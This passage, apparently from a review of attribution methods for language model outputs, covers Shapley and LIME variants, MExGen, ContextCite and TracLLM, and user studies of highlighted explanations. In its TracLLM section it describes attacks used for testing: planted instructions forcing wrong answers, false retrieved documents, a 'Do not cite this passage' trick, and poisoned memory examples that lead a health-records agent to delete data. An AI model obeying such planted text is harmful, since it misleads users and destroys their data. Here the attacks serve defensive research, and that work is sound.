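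Storing answers restores all three axioms, but only for the stored answers. A second explanation with newly drawn answers can give different scores, and a reader who sees only one explanation will not know this. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, but Naudot and colleagues point out that this does not by itself restore efficiency, because two averages for the same coalition can still differ. Storing and reusing the average would reduce the noise and restore efficiency, but with five answers per coalition, the earlier total of 150,000 generated tokens rises to 750,000.

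In their experiment, gpt-4.1-mini suggested a diagnosis from lists of symptoms, with each symptom as a unit. The researchers compared implementations that generate fewer answers with a reference version that generates a new answer every time. The version with stored answers agreed with the reference most consistently across list lengths, while leave-one-out fluctuated. Because the reference scores were random, the test measures how well the other versions reproduce them, but not how close any version comes to the model's average behaviour.

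### From sentences to phrases

Another way to save computation is to score large units first and divide only the important ones. This is the principle behind MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose. Its inputs are a context, the model's answer and a value function, and it works in four steps:

1. Divide the context into sentences and score each sentence.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
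3. Select a few of the highest-scoring sentences, with a minimum score if desired.
4. Divide the selected sentences into phrases or words, and score the resulting mixture of large and small units.

MExGen can calculate the scores with leave-one-out, or with C-LIME or L-SHAP, which are versions of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. C-LIME uses about five or ten coalitions per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time, so the shortened texts stay closer to the original than LIME's default samples do. L-SHAP removes a unit only in combination with its near neighbours.

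For an article with 30 sentences of five phrases each, scoring all 150 phrases with ten coalitions per unit would take 1,500 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 300. If MExGen then splits the top three sentences into phrases, scoring the resulting 27 sentences and 15 phrases takes another 420, for a total of 720. For larger models, the researchers removed each sentence once and then used about as many coalitions as the article had phrases, which would take roughly 180 runs here.

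The savings depend on the first step finding the right sentences. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out may give both a low score, and MExGen will then never analyze their smaller parts.

To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and added up the effect on the answer. MExGen beat SHAP's grouped-words method in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, although SHAP had at least as many runs. For questions answered by Llama-3-8B, MExGen (with C-LIME) scored 56.4 and SHAP scored 38.5, where higher is better. For DistilBART's summaries of short BBC-style news articles, MExGen scored 13.6 and SHAP scored 9.4. Like comprehensiveness, this test favours methods that remove text, but that matters less here because both methods do so.

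An alternative that takes less compute is to prompt the model to identify which parts of the context it used. On one set of news articles, DeepSeek-V3's own ranking scored 13.5, almost as high as MExGen's 14.1. The gap was wider on the other set, 10.5 to 12.7. Granite-3.3, a much smaller model, scored about half as high as MExGen when the researchers used log-probability.

### Tracing an answer to a passage

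When a model answers from many documents, a reader may only want to know which passages the answer came from. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) adapts LIME to this task. It divides the context into sources, such as sentences, then removes random subsets of them and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear surrogate with the lasso, weighting all samples equally, and uses the coefficients as the sources' scores.

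ContextCite uses 64 samples by default, according to Wang and colleagues. A text of about 11,000 words, split into 100-word passages, has about 110 scores to estimate. With fewer samples than scores, the result relies on the lasso's assumption that only a few passages matter. This assumption is reasonable for a question about a date, but less so for a summary of a whole meeting.

TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' own method, searches for the *K* most influential texts. Its inputs are the instruction, the context, the answer and a choice of *K*. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the search runs as follows:

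1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single unit.
3. Keep the five highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Halve the groups that remain, and repeat the scoring until each contains one passage.

After six rounds, TracLLM has scored at most 58 groups. With 20 random orders for each Shapley estimate, this takes about 1,160 runs, compared with about 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly. The early rounds still take a lot of computation because the groups contain a lot of text.

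TracLLM's final scores differ from Shapley values because of two adjustments. Suppose one document says that a drug contains a certain ingredient, another says that this ingredient is unsafe in pregnancy, and the answer needs both. Under the Shapley calculation, whichever document is added to the prompt second gets full credit, so on average each gets half. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a text's contributions, which gives both documents a score near 1. It also scores each text by leave-one-out and by testing it alone, doubles the leave-one-out score, and uses the highest of the three results. The scores no longer add up to the change in output, but this matters little if the aim is to find the documents.

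Wang and colleagues prove that the search will not discard a relevant text in two situations, provided *K* is at least the number of relevant texts. In the first, the model gives the answer only when all the relevant texts are present. In the second, it gives the answer whenever at least one is present. The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as an answer that needs one document together with either of two others, and it assumes exact Shapley values, whereas the experiments estimate them.

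The main tests used planted texts, so the researchers knew which passages to look for. In one, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer into long documents. In the other, up to five of the 50 documents that a search system retrieved were false. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text. Times are averages per answer for Llama-3.1-8B on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

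| Method | Planted instructions | Time | False documents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 2 s | 0.74 | 1 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.82 | 152 s |
| ContextCite, 500 samples | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |

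Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy left the others to produce the wrong answer. It came close to the best methods in the MExGen experiments, probably because news articles rarely repeat the same fact five times. Since any one copy was enough to produce the wrong answer, testing each passage alone was as precise as TracLLM for the planted instructions, and it was about a hundred times faster. When the wrong answer required two planted texts together, testing each passage alone found only 14% of those texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

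GPT-4o, a stronger model, was better at citing its own sources, with a precision of 0.88 on the false documents, but this fell to 0.50 when each of them ended with "Do not cite this passage." A method that measures the effect of removing text does not depend on the model's own citations.

These methods can therefore be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that TracLLM selected, the success rate of planted instructions in one dataset fell from 77% to 3%. They also tested TracLLM on 303 Reddit comments from a well-known case in which Google's AI search summary advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, and it found the joke behind the advice. The test used Llama-3.1-8B instead of Google's model, so it identified the comment that would most influence Llama. Still, a reader who sees that comment can immediately judge the advice, which helps with the third premise in a way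 that a coloured word often does not.

On ordinary questions, GPT-4o-mini judged that TracLLM's top passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. In the other cases, TracLLM or the judge may have been wrong, or the passage may have influenced the answer without supporting it. Each explanation took almost 11 minutes for stories of about 18,000 words, and Wang and colleagues recommend the method for investigations in which speed is not the main concern.

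### When the context repeats itself

Retrieved documents often copy one another, and long conversations restate the same instructions. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever its context states a fact at least once. The table shows the score of a passage that states the fact, and how that score changes when a second passage repeats it.

| Method | One passage | Each of two passages |
|---|---|---|
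| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each passage alone | 1 | 1 |

The answer is the same throughout, and each score is correct by its own definition. But a reader who sees two zeros may conclude that the model did not use the fact, and one who sees two ones may think two independent sources confirmed it.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE to deal with repetition. It scores each unit by its conditional mutual information with the output,

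$$I(C_i;\,T\mid C_{-i})$$

which measures how much unit *C*ᵢ reveals about the output *T* to someone who already knows all the other units. RISE then divides each score by the total. The aim is to credit only information that the rest of the context doesn't contain.

They illustrate this with directions to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third gives different directions. They argue that if the traveller turns left, an explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost no credit. But their formula treats both people alike, and they prove that exact duplicates each score zero. If five retrieved pages repeat the same false claim, none of them will get any credit for the answer it caused. Scoring the copies together with the paper's formula for groups would avoid this, but the software would first have to recognise which passages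 make the same claim.

The experiments are small and give RISE little support. On 20 question-answering prompts, Sengupta and colleagues added repeated or reworded material that left the model's output unchanged, and compared explanations before and after. The rank correlation between the two was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for a perturbation method. They say that RISE is meant to move credit away from copies, so its rankings should change. This is possible, but a noisy method's rankings would change too. On their measure of how far duplicates split the credit, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.50 and the perturbation method 0.73, but attention did best with 0.29. In a second set of tests, with GPT-2, the published results for RISE and leave-one-out are identical.

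In another example, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, while a simplified version of RISE gave it almost none. Removing the question obviously changes the answer, but the reader learns nothing about the sources from that change. MExGen avoids this problem by keeping the question in every coalition and scoring only the context.

### Answers that follow reasoning or tool calls

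Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anyone who removes part of the prompt must then decide whether to keep that reasoning or have the model produce it again. If *r* is the original reasoning and *a* the answer, the two options are

$$v_{\text{kept}}(S)=\log p(a\mid x_S,r)\qquad v_{\text{new}}(S)=\log\sum_{r'}p(r'\mid x_S)\,p(a\mid x_S,r')$$

where *r*′ runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write.

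Suppose a lawyer asks about a contract, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Clause 14 caps liability at one million dollars." If the explanation method removes clause 14 but keeps this sentence, the model can copy the figure from its own reasoning. The probability of the original answer might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, and clause 14 would seem unimportant. If the model instead reasons again without the clause, the probability might fall to 0.05. The first calculation measures only the clause's influence on the final step, while the second includes its influence through the reasoning. A long answer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its later tokens depend on its earlier ones.

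The lawyer probably wants the second calculation, which takes much more computation. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each 300-token answer, 500 coalitions require 2.65 million generated tokens, nearly 18 times as many as before. Generating new reasoning once per coalition also samples only one of the many lines of reasoning the model could produce. Naudot and colleagues note that attribution becomes increasingly difficult for reasoning models because each run takes so much computation. If a provider hides the reasoning, the first calculation may not be possible.

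Naudot and colleagues suggest scoring how much each reasoning step contributes to the answer. This could show, for example, that an arithmetic step decided the result. But reasoning often restates earlier conclusions, so removing a step may have little effect if a later one repeats it. The scores would also describe the influence of the written reasoning, which can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, according to research cited by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. An influential step is therefore not necessarily a complete or accurate reason for the answer.

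Tool use makes generated answers even harder to explain. If a model searches the web, removing a word from the user's request may change the search query and the documents it returns. The context then contains different units from one coalition to the next. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a record, are also unsafe to repeat for the hundreds of runs an explanation can require. A developer can replay recorded tool results instead, but the explanation will then cover how the model used those results, not why it called the tool.

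Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM in a setting where replay was enough. An agent for health records planned its actions using 50 examples from its memory, three of which an attacker had written to make it delete data. Across five versions of the attack, removing the five examples that TracLLM selected cut the success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%. TracLLM had a clear target because the memory was fixed and the harmful action was easy to recognise. An agent that carries out dozens of searches and revises its plan after each one does not have a fixed set of units like this.

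## What readers do with highlighted words

Even perfectly accurate attribution scores would calibrate trust only if people read them correctly and acted on them sensibly. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict a model's outputs, to say how important a highlighted word seems, and to accept or reject a model's advice. The experiments below used classifiers or multiple-choice questions, mostly with short inputs, so they do not show how people would use attribution scores for a long generated answer.

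### Predicting a model's outputs

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Someone who has learned from an explanation why a classifier labelled one review favourable should be better at guessing how it will label another. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other kinds of explanation help people do this. They used two classifiers, one that labelled sentences from film reviews and one that predicted from a table of facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

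In the "forward" test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the "counterfactual" test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output on the edited version. They then tried again with an explanation of the original output.

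The design included four controls that earlier tests had lacked in whole or in part:

- Participants never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict. LIME's display includes the model's probability, so it would have given the answer away.
- Everyone made the same predictions with and without explanations, which gave each method a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half. Otherwise, a participant could have judged each film review for themselves, assumed that the model agreed, and been right about 81% of the time, which was the classifier's accuracy.
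- Participants had to answer every item, so a method could not score well by helping only with easy cases.

The table shows LIME's results for both tests combined. The starting accuracy is an average over the participants for all five methods.

| | Film reviews | Income tables |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +0.99 points | +11.25 points |
| 95% interval for the change | −8.59 to +10.57 | +2.42 to +20.08 |
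| *p*-value | .834 | .014 |

The text result is inconclusive. The interval includes both a meaningful gain of ten points and a loss of eight. A *p*-value of .834 means that a change at least this large would be common if LIME had no effect, but also fairly common if it had a modest one. The estimate comes from only 190 responses by a few people. The experiment also does not establish that LIME helps less with text than with tables. The two estimates differ by about 10 points, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 13 points either way if the groups are treated as independent.

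The result for tables also needs some caution. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and dataset, and if no method had any effect, the chance of at least one *p*-value as low as .014 would be about 13%. They also attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants saw the same questions twice and may have improved with practice. Like the husky study, the experiment had no control group that repeated the task without explanations.

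One of their examples suggests how LIME can fail on text. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" favourable. LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, added to a starting value of 0.91. Taken literally, this means the review would stay strongly favourable with all five words removed. The edited version changed only three of them, and the classifier rated it unfavourable. Readers would have had no reason to expect this from the weights, and only 7 of 13 responses were right after participants had seen explanations of various kinds.

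Participants nevertheless gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, 4.78 out of 7, for showing why the system "thought what it did", though the averages were imprecise. Ratings did not reliably predict participants' accuracy. On the text task, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A developer who only asks users whether explanations are helpful may therefore learn little about whether users understand the model.

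### How people read the colours

Predicting a model's output is difficult, and people might fail at it even if they read the explanation correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) set a much easier task in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with colours indicating how important the words were to the model, and asked them to rate that importance for one of the words on a scale from 1 to 7.

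The researchers gave each participant a different set of random scores, so any consistent pattern in the 7,500 ratings that did not follow the colours had to come from the reader, the sentence or the display. They fitted a statistical model to separate these influences.

Deeper colours led people to rate words as more important, but other factors also affected the ratings. People gave lower ratings to short words and higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong sentiment. Ratings also varied with capitalisation, a word's grammatical role and how far the participant had got through the session. Schuff and colleagues had expected word length to matter because a long word covers a larger coloured area, and sentiment to matter because people may assume that the model reasons as they do.

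Both effects could hide a negation. Suppose an explanation gives "not" and "disappointing" the same score. "Not" is shorter and has little sentiment of its own, so readers will tend to see it as less important, even though it may reverse the meaning of the sentence. Readers could therefore get the wrong impression even if the scores are entirely faithful.

Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again with German fact-checking texts, and also when they replaced the random scores with Integrated Gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) then reproduced, with SHAP values on Wikipedia sentences, the effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and place in the session. It also reports that the words next to a highlighted word affect how people interpret that word.

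Better displays can correct some of this. In experiments by Schuff and colleagues, bar charts removed the influence of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced the drift over the session. These changes are an easy way to help readers understand the scores, at least for short texts. However, the studies measured how important words seemed to participants, who did not have to act on what they saw.

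### Spotting fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the first experiments on how people act on highlighted words. Crowd workers were asked to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Other crowd workers had written the 800 fakes by imagining a stay at one of 20 Chicago hotels. Each group of 80 participants received a different amount of help from a classifier, ranging from none to highlighted words or its prediction.

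The classifier was linear, so the researchers could highlight words according to its actual weights. This avoids LIME's random sampling and the problem of broken sentences. If faithful highlights were enough to calibrate trust, these highlights should have calibrated it.

People working alone did little better than guessing, and help from the classifier made them accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong. Their accuracy rose to 74.6% in the condition that a later review of the evidence chose for comparison. It would have been another 12 points higher if they had accepted every prediction.

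The participants had little chance of judging the classifier's reasons. In the newsgroup study, anyone could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The example in the title of a follow-up by Lai and others, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), is much harder to judge. A reader who learns that the word "Chicago" counted as a sign of a fake review cannot tell from general knowledge whether that is a good reason or an accident of the data.

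The follow-up used tutorials meant to teach people such patterns before they began, and highlighted the ten most important words for either a linear classifier or BERT. The results were similar. The models did better than every group they assisted. In the comparison the same later review chose, people scored 54.6% alone and 74.0% with help, while the model scored 86.3%.

### LIME when people and model are equally good

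That later review appears in Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which contains the most direct test of LIME's effect on reliance. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the first author of the LIME paper, is a co-author. The researchers noticed that in nearly all earlier experiments where explanations had improved people's decisions, the model alone would have done better. They wanted to know whether explanations help when the decision can't simply be left to either the person or the model.

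The experiment used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, each clearly favourable or unfavourable. A RoBERTa classifier was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, or 84%. In a pilot, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by accepting every prediction.

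About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone. Another saw the model's prediction and its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the model was right. Other groups also saw LIME's highlights, either for the predicted label only or for both labels. The experiment therefore tested what LIME adds to a prediction shown with a confidence score, not to a prediction shown alone.

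| Beer reviews | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82% | 9 points |
| Model alone | 84% | |
| People with prediction and confidence | 89% | 5 points |
| The same, with LIME for the predicted label | 88% | 6 points |

People and model together did better than either alone, but adding LIME made no statistically significant difference, either in the last two rows (*p* = .24) or in the corresponding comparison for book reviews (*p* = .22). With about 100 people per group, a large benefit would probably have been visible, so this is stronger evidence than the text result from Hase and Bansal.

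On the beer reviews, LIME's highlights for the predicted label raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The averages don't show this change. Because there were only two labels, it means people accepted the model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The same happened in a third task, which used law-school admission questions and written explanations.

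As in the earlier worked example, overall accuracy can hide such a shift. Because the model was right about five times as often as it was wrong, accepting one percentage point more of the right advice offsets accepting about five points more of the wrong advice. A team that accepts 94% of the right advice and 37% of the wrong advice scores 89%, while a team that accepts 96% and 54% scores 88%, even though it is far worse at catching the model's errors. These acceptance rates are invented, but they match the two accuracies in the table.

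The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about them, highlights for the predicted label raised accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% of those who judged beer reviews. Highlights may do less harm, or even help, when readers can easily see that the model's answer is wrong.

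### Why confidence was hard to beat

The confidence score already gave participants a good idea of where the errors were. In each set of reviews, the model made one mistake among the 25 predictions it was most confident about and seven among the other 25. LIME's highlights could have added something useful only by helping participants tell right predictions from wrong ones within these groups.

Highlighted words might not help readers notice a model's mistake. If a reviewer praises a book's opening and then condemns the rest, a model may give the criticism too little weight and wrongly label the review favourable. LIME will highlight the praise, which did influence the model and is a good reason to call a review favourable. Bansal and colleagues point out that a participant could stop reading at a highlighted first sentence and miss the negative ending.

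Highlighting the evidence for both labels was meant to prevent over-reliance on the model. In the pilot, it reduced over-reliance but also helped people less when the model was right. The researchers then tried an adaptive display, which showed evidence for both labels only when the model's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the uncertain predictions less often, as intended, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. To benefit from doubting a prediction, people also had to find the right answer themselves.

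More convincing highlights did not help either. For each review, one of the researchers chose a short phrase to support each label, and another version of the adaptive display showed these phrases instead of LIME's words. For the beer reviews, 53% of participants called these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but their decisions were no better. The chosen phrases were plausible reasons for each label but not evidence of how RoBERTa had reached its prediction.

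Across the three tasks, 42% of the participants who had seen explanations mentioned in their written comments that they had used them in some way. Only 17 people, or about 5%, described using them to check the model's reasoning, as the argument for LIME requires. One of them wrote that the model "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this made them cautious. Another 9% or so used the highlights to read faster.

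The experiment measured only accuracy, but highlighting also helps people read faster. Saving time might justify a small loss of accuracy when reviewers must process hundreds of texts. However, reviewers who read only the highlighted words may miss evidence the model didn't use, which could make their judgement less independent.

Bansal and colleagues also note that their participants saw the model's advice before forming an opinion. Asking people to decide first might make them less likely to follow that advice. The participants were crowd workers doing everyday tasks, so specialists may behave differently.

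### Shapley values and similar examples

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants first used eight facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own answer and the model's. The evidence is indirect for text, but the experiment compares SHAP-style scores with model confidence in a setting where people had a reasonable chance of doing as well as the model. The model was right 75% of the time, and people alone were right about 65% of the time.

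People who saw the model's confidence adopted its answer more often when confidence was high. Those who saw a bar chart of Shapley values, or only the prediction, adopted it about equally often at every level of confidence. The chart result is surprising because the bars for and against an answer nearly cancel out when the prediction is uncertain. Participants who saw the chart either did not add up the bars or did not act on the result.

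The study's weakness is its size. Only nine people saw the Shapley values, and the researchers compared them with groups of nine from an earlier experiment. With such small groups, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the groups were large enough to detect the effect of a confidence score, so the effect of the bar chart was probably smaller.

Other evidence suggests that showing readers similar examples may help more than showing scores. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two while participants thought aloud. Feature-based explanations, such as highlighted words, did not improve decisions and increased over-reliance. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the model together outperform either alone.

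In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the two tasks were predicting income from census data and predicting a person's profession from a short biography. In both, people's average accuracy was highest with similar examples. With highlights, it was lowest for income, below that of people given no advice, and second highest for biographies. Not every difference between these averages was statistically significant.

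Suppose a model reads a biography and labels the person a professor because the text mentions "university" and "teaches". Both words look like good reasons. If the reader also sees that the two most similar people in the training data were surgeons who taught at university hospitals, they have a reason to doubt this label. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that people draw on intuitions about the likely answer, the features and the model's limitations. Highlighted words mainly engage the intuition about features, while a similar training example can also reveal a limitation.

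The advantage may not hold everywhere, because similar cases can be persuasive even when they are misleading. In the earlier experiment on explanation styles, people who saw examples also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

### Laypeople and experts

Experts' knowledge lets them judge the reasons in an explanation, but it could also make them accept a sensible-looking explanation that does not describe the model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The study used images, but text explanations involve the same conflict between being faithful and being plausible.

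Participants looked at pictures of butterflies and chest X-rays with highlighted regions. Each picture came with a faithfulness score for the explanation between 0 and 1, which the researchers defined as the share of slightly altered inputs on which a simple surrogate and the model gave the same or similar outputs. The researchers invented the models, highlights and scores so that they could combine them freely. A highlight marked either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very high or very low.

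For each picture, participants rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Doctors were the experts on X-rays. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male butterflies from female ones, so the students were the experts on that task. The table shows how much the average answer changed.

| Comparison | Laypeople, butterflies | Laypeople, X-rays | Experts, butterflies | Experts, X-rays |
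|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant highlight, high faithfulness | −0.10 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant highlight, low faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, relevant highlight | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, irrelevant highlight | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople's trust follows faithfulness, while experts' trust follows agreement with what they already know. The evidence about experts is clear, since all four effects of a relevant highlight were statistically significant, including those where the faithfulness score was very low. A doctor is reassured by a false explanation when they recommend a model because it seems to use the right part of the lung, even though the score beside the picture shows that the highlight does not describe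 the model. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important" to them than the score.

The conclusion about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four effects of faithfulness was significant, and students judging X-rays hardly responded to the score. The largest effect of faithfulness in the table, 0.82, was for the doctors. Its p-value narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 36 tests, or about 0.0014. (The paper prints this threshold as 0.0001, but the results it marks as significant fit 0.0014.) So the doctors may have taken faithfulness into account when the highlight also made medical sense.

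The researchers gave the laypeople a number for faithfulness and explained what it meant, so the laypeople did not detect faithfulness from the highlights either. LIME and SHAP do not normally show users such a number, and the earlier disagreements between tests of faithfulness suggest that a reliable one would be hard to calculate. Without it, a layperson has little basis for judging faithfulness, and an expert can judge only whether the explanation seems plausible.

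### Language models as substitute readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models in place of human participants. The model is given the explanations and predicts a classifier's outputs, as the students did in Hase and Bansal's experiment. If its predictions resembled people's, a developer could compare dozens of explanation methods in an afternoon.

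Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models standing in for human readers can predict a classifier's labels well without using the explanations. They tested four language models with up to 15 billion parameters on classifiers for film reviews, news topics, emotions and professions. Each language model saw examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations such as LIME's, and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts.

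The classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet some language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. A score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. These models had seen none of the classifier's predictions, so they must have made many of the same mistakes when solving the task themselves. Balancing right and wrong predictions, one of the safeguards in Hase and Bansal's experiment, therefore does not prevent this shortcut.

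Adding explanations made only a small difference. Scores rose with three of the four language models and fell with Llama-3.1-8B. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. On one set of film reviews, the language models gave the true label almost every time, whatever else they had received. Explanations helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder to solve directly.

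One possible remedy is to hide the labels' names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the language model has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that "Class 0" comes with the explanation "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real method in the comparison because it revealed what the hidden labels meant. A highlighted word such as "surgery" could partly reveal a label's meaning in the same way.

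Poché and colleagues do not claim that language models never use explanations, and larger models or models that reason before answering might behave differently. People can also ignore explanations, since anyone who reads a film review can judge it without LIME. A low gain from explanations in these tests may mean that the task was too easy, and a high one that the explanations leaked the answer.

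Kenny and colleagues are more optimistic, but they ask for less. They used 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repeat five earlier experiments, and checked only whether the models ranked the conditions in the same order as people had. Suppose that people's average score with explanation *i* is μᵢ, and that the language model's average differs from it by an error εᵢ. The model is certain to rank two explanations correctly if

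$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

The language model can therefore be wrong about both averages and still rank them correctly, as long as its errors are similar. If it overestimates everyone's accuracy by 15 points, the order stays the same. This makes substitutes more promising for comparing very different explanations than similar ones. In the beer-review experiment, LIME and confidence alone differed by one point, so errors that differed by slightly more than that could reverse the order.

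To study reliance, Kenny and colleagues repeated Chen, Liao and colleagues' comparison of highlights and similar examples. On the income task, the rankings produced by all 14 language models correlated positively with people's. But there were only three conditions to rank, and half of the six possible orders correlate positively with the human order. Only four models reproduced that order exactly. The agreement of all 14 is unlikely to be chance, but models trained on similar data and given the same materials are not 14 independent tests.

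The control condition also lacked the classifier's prediction, while the other two conditions included both a prediction and an explanation. A difference from the control could therefore come from the prediction, the explanation or both. The experiment did not compare predictions with highlights to the same predictions without them, which is the important comparison for LIME.

The biography task would have been more relevant to text, but the language models did so well on it without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. Kenny and colleagues therefore treat the income task as their main result, and they advise particular caution with text classification. The models also received LIME's scores as written numbers, so their answers could not show the effect of a long word's larger coloured area. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations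 before testing them on people.

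## Whether a faithful explanation would be enough

Even if LIME and SHAP produced exact scores and every reader understood them, the argument for calibrated trust would still depend on its last two premises, that readers can judge the reasons they are shown and that good reasons go with correct outputs. The last premise can fail even when the other three hold, as a simple factual question shows.

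### The capital of Australia

Two language models receive the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One answers Canberra and the other Sydney. An explanation method removes words from the question and measures how much the probability of each model's answer falls. For both models, removing "capital" or "Australia" causes a large drop, and removing any other word changes almost nothing. Both explanations therefore highlight "capital" and "Australia".

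The explanations are faithful, because each model depended on those two words. The reader can also see that the words are good reasons, since any sensible answer has to depend on them. But the same words are highlighted for the right answer and the wrong one, so the highlights can't help the readers who need them, those who don't already know the capital, decide which model to believe.

The second model's mistake is in what it associates with the two words. That association is in the model's weights, but attribution scores cover only the input, so a more accurate method would highlight the same words.

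A different faulty model might ignore "capital" and name the best-known city of any country in the question. Its explanation would highlight only "Australia", and a careful reader could notice that "capital" is not highlighted and doubt the answer. Highlights can therefore expose some wrong answers to factual questions, but only when the mistake affects which words the model uses.

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader can learn from a highlight. If *E* is a kind of explanation, such as one that highlights sensible words, then

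$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction compares how often this kind of explanation accompanies right and wrong answers. If it is equally common with both, the fraction is 1 and the explanation should not change the reader's confidence.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its highlights are sensible for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer with sensible highlights then has an 82% chance of being right, and one with odd highlights has a 57% chance. A reader who rejects answers with odd highlights will do better only if their own answers in those cases are right more than 57% of the time.

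### When highlights can reveal an error

Three conditions have to hold for highlighted words to expose a wrong answer:

1. The error depends on particular words in the input.
2. Those words stand out in the explanation.
3. The reader knows that they are irrelevant.

All three conditions hold when the newsgroup classifier mislabels a Christian message because of the word "Posting". The second fails if an error comes from the small effects of many words. The third fails for cues like "Chicago" in the hotel reviews, because few readers can judge whether such cues are valid.

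Ignoring a relevant word can also cause an error. A model asked "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" might overlook "not" and name a safe drug. An exact score near zero for "not" would reveal the mistake, but only if the reader noticed that the word wasn't highlighted.

Many language model errors fail the first condition. Some come from missing knowledge, such as the Sydney answer or an answer that names a minister who has since left office. Others come from faulty inference. If a train leaves at 22:40 and takes three hours and 35 minutes, a model that adds incorrectly may say it arrives at 01:15 instead of 02:15. The explanation will highlight the departure time and the duration, just as it would for the correct answer.

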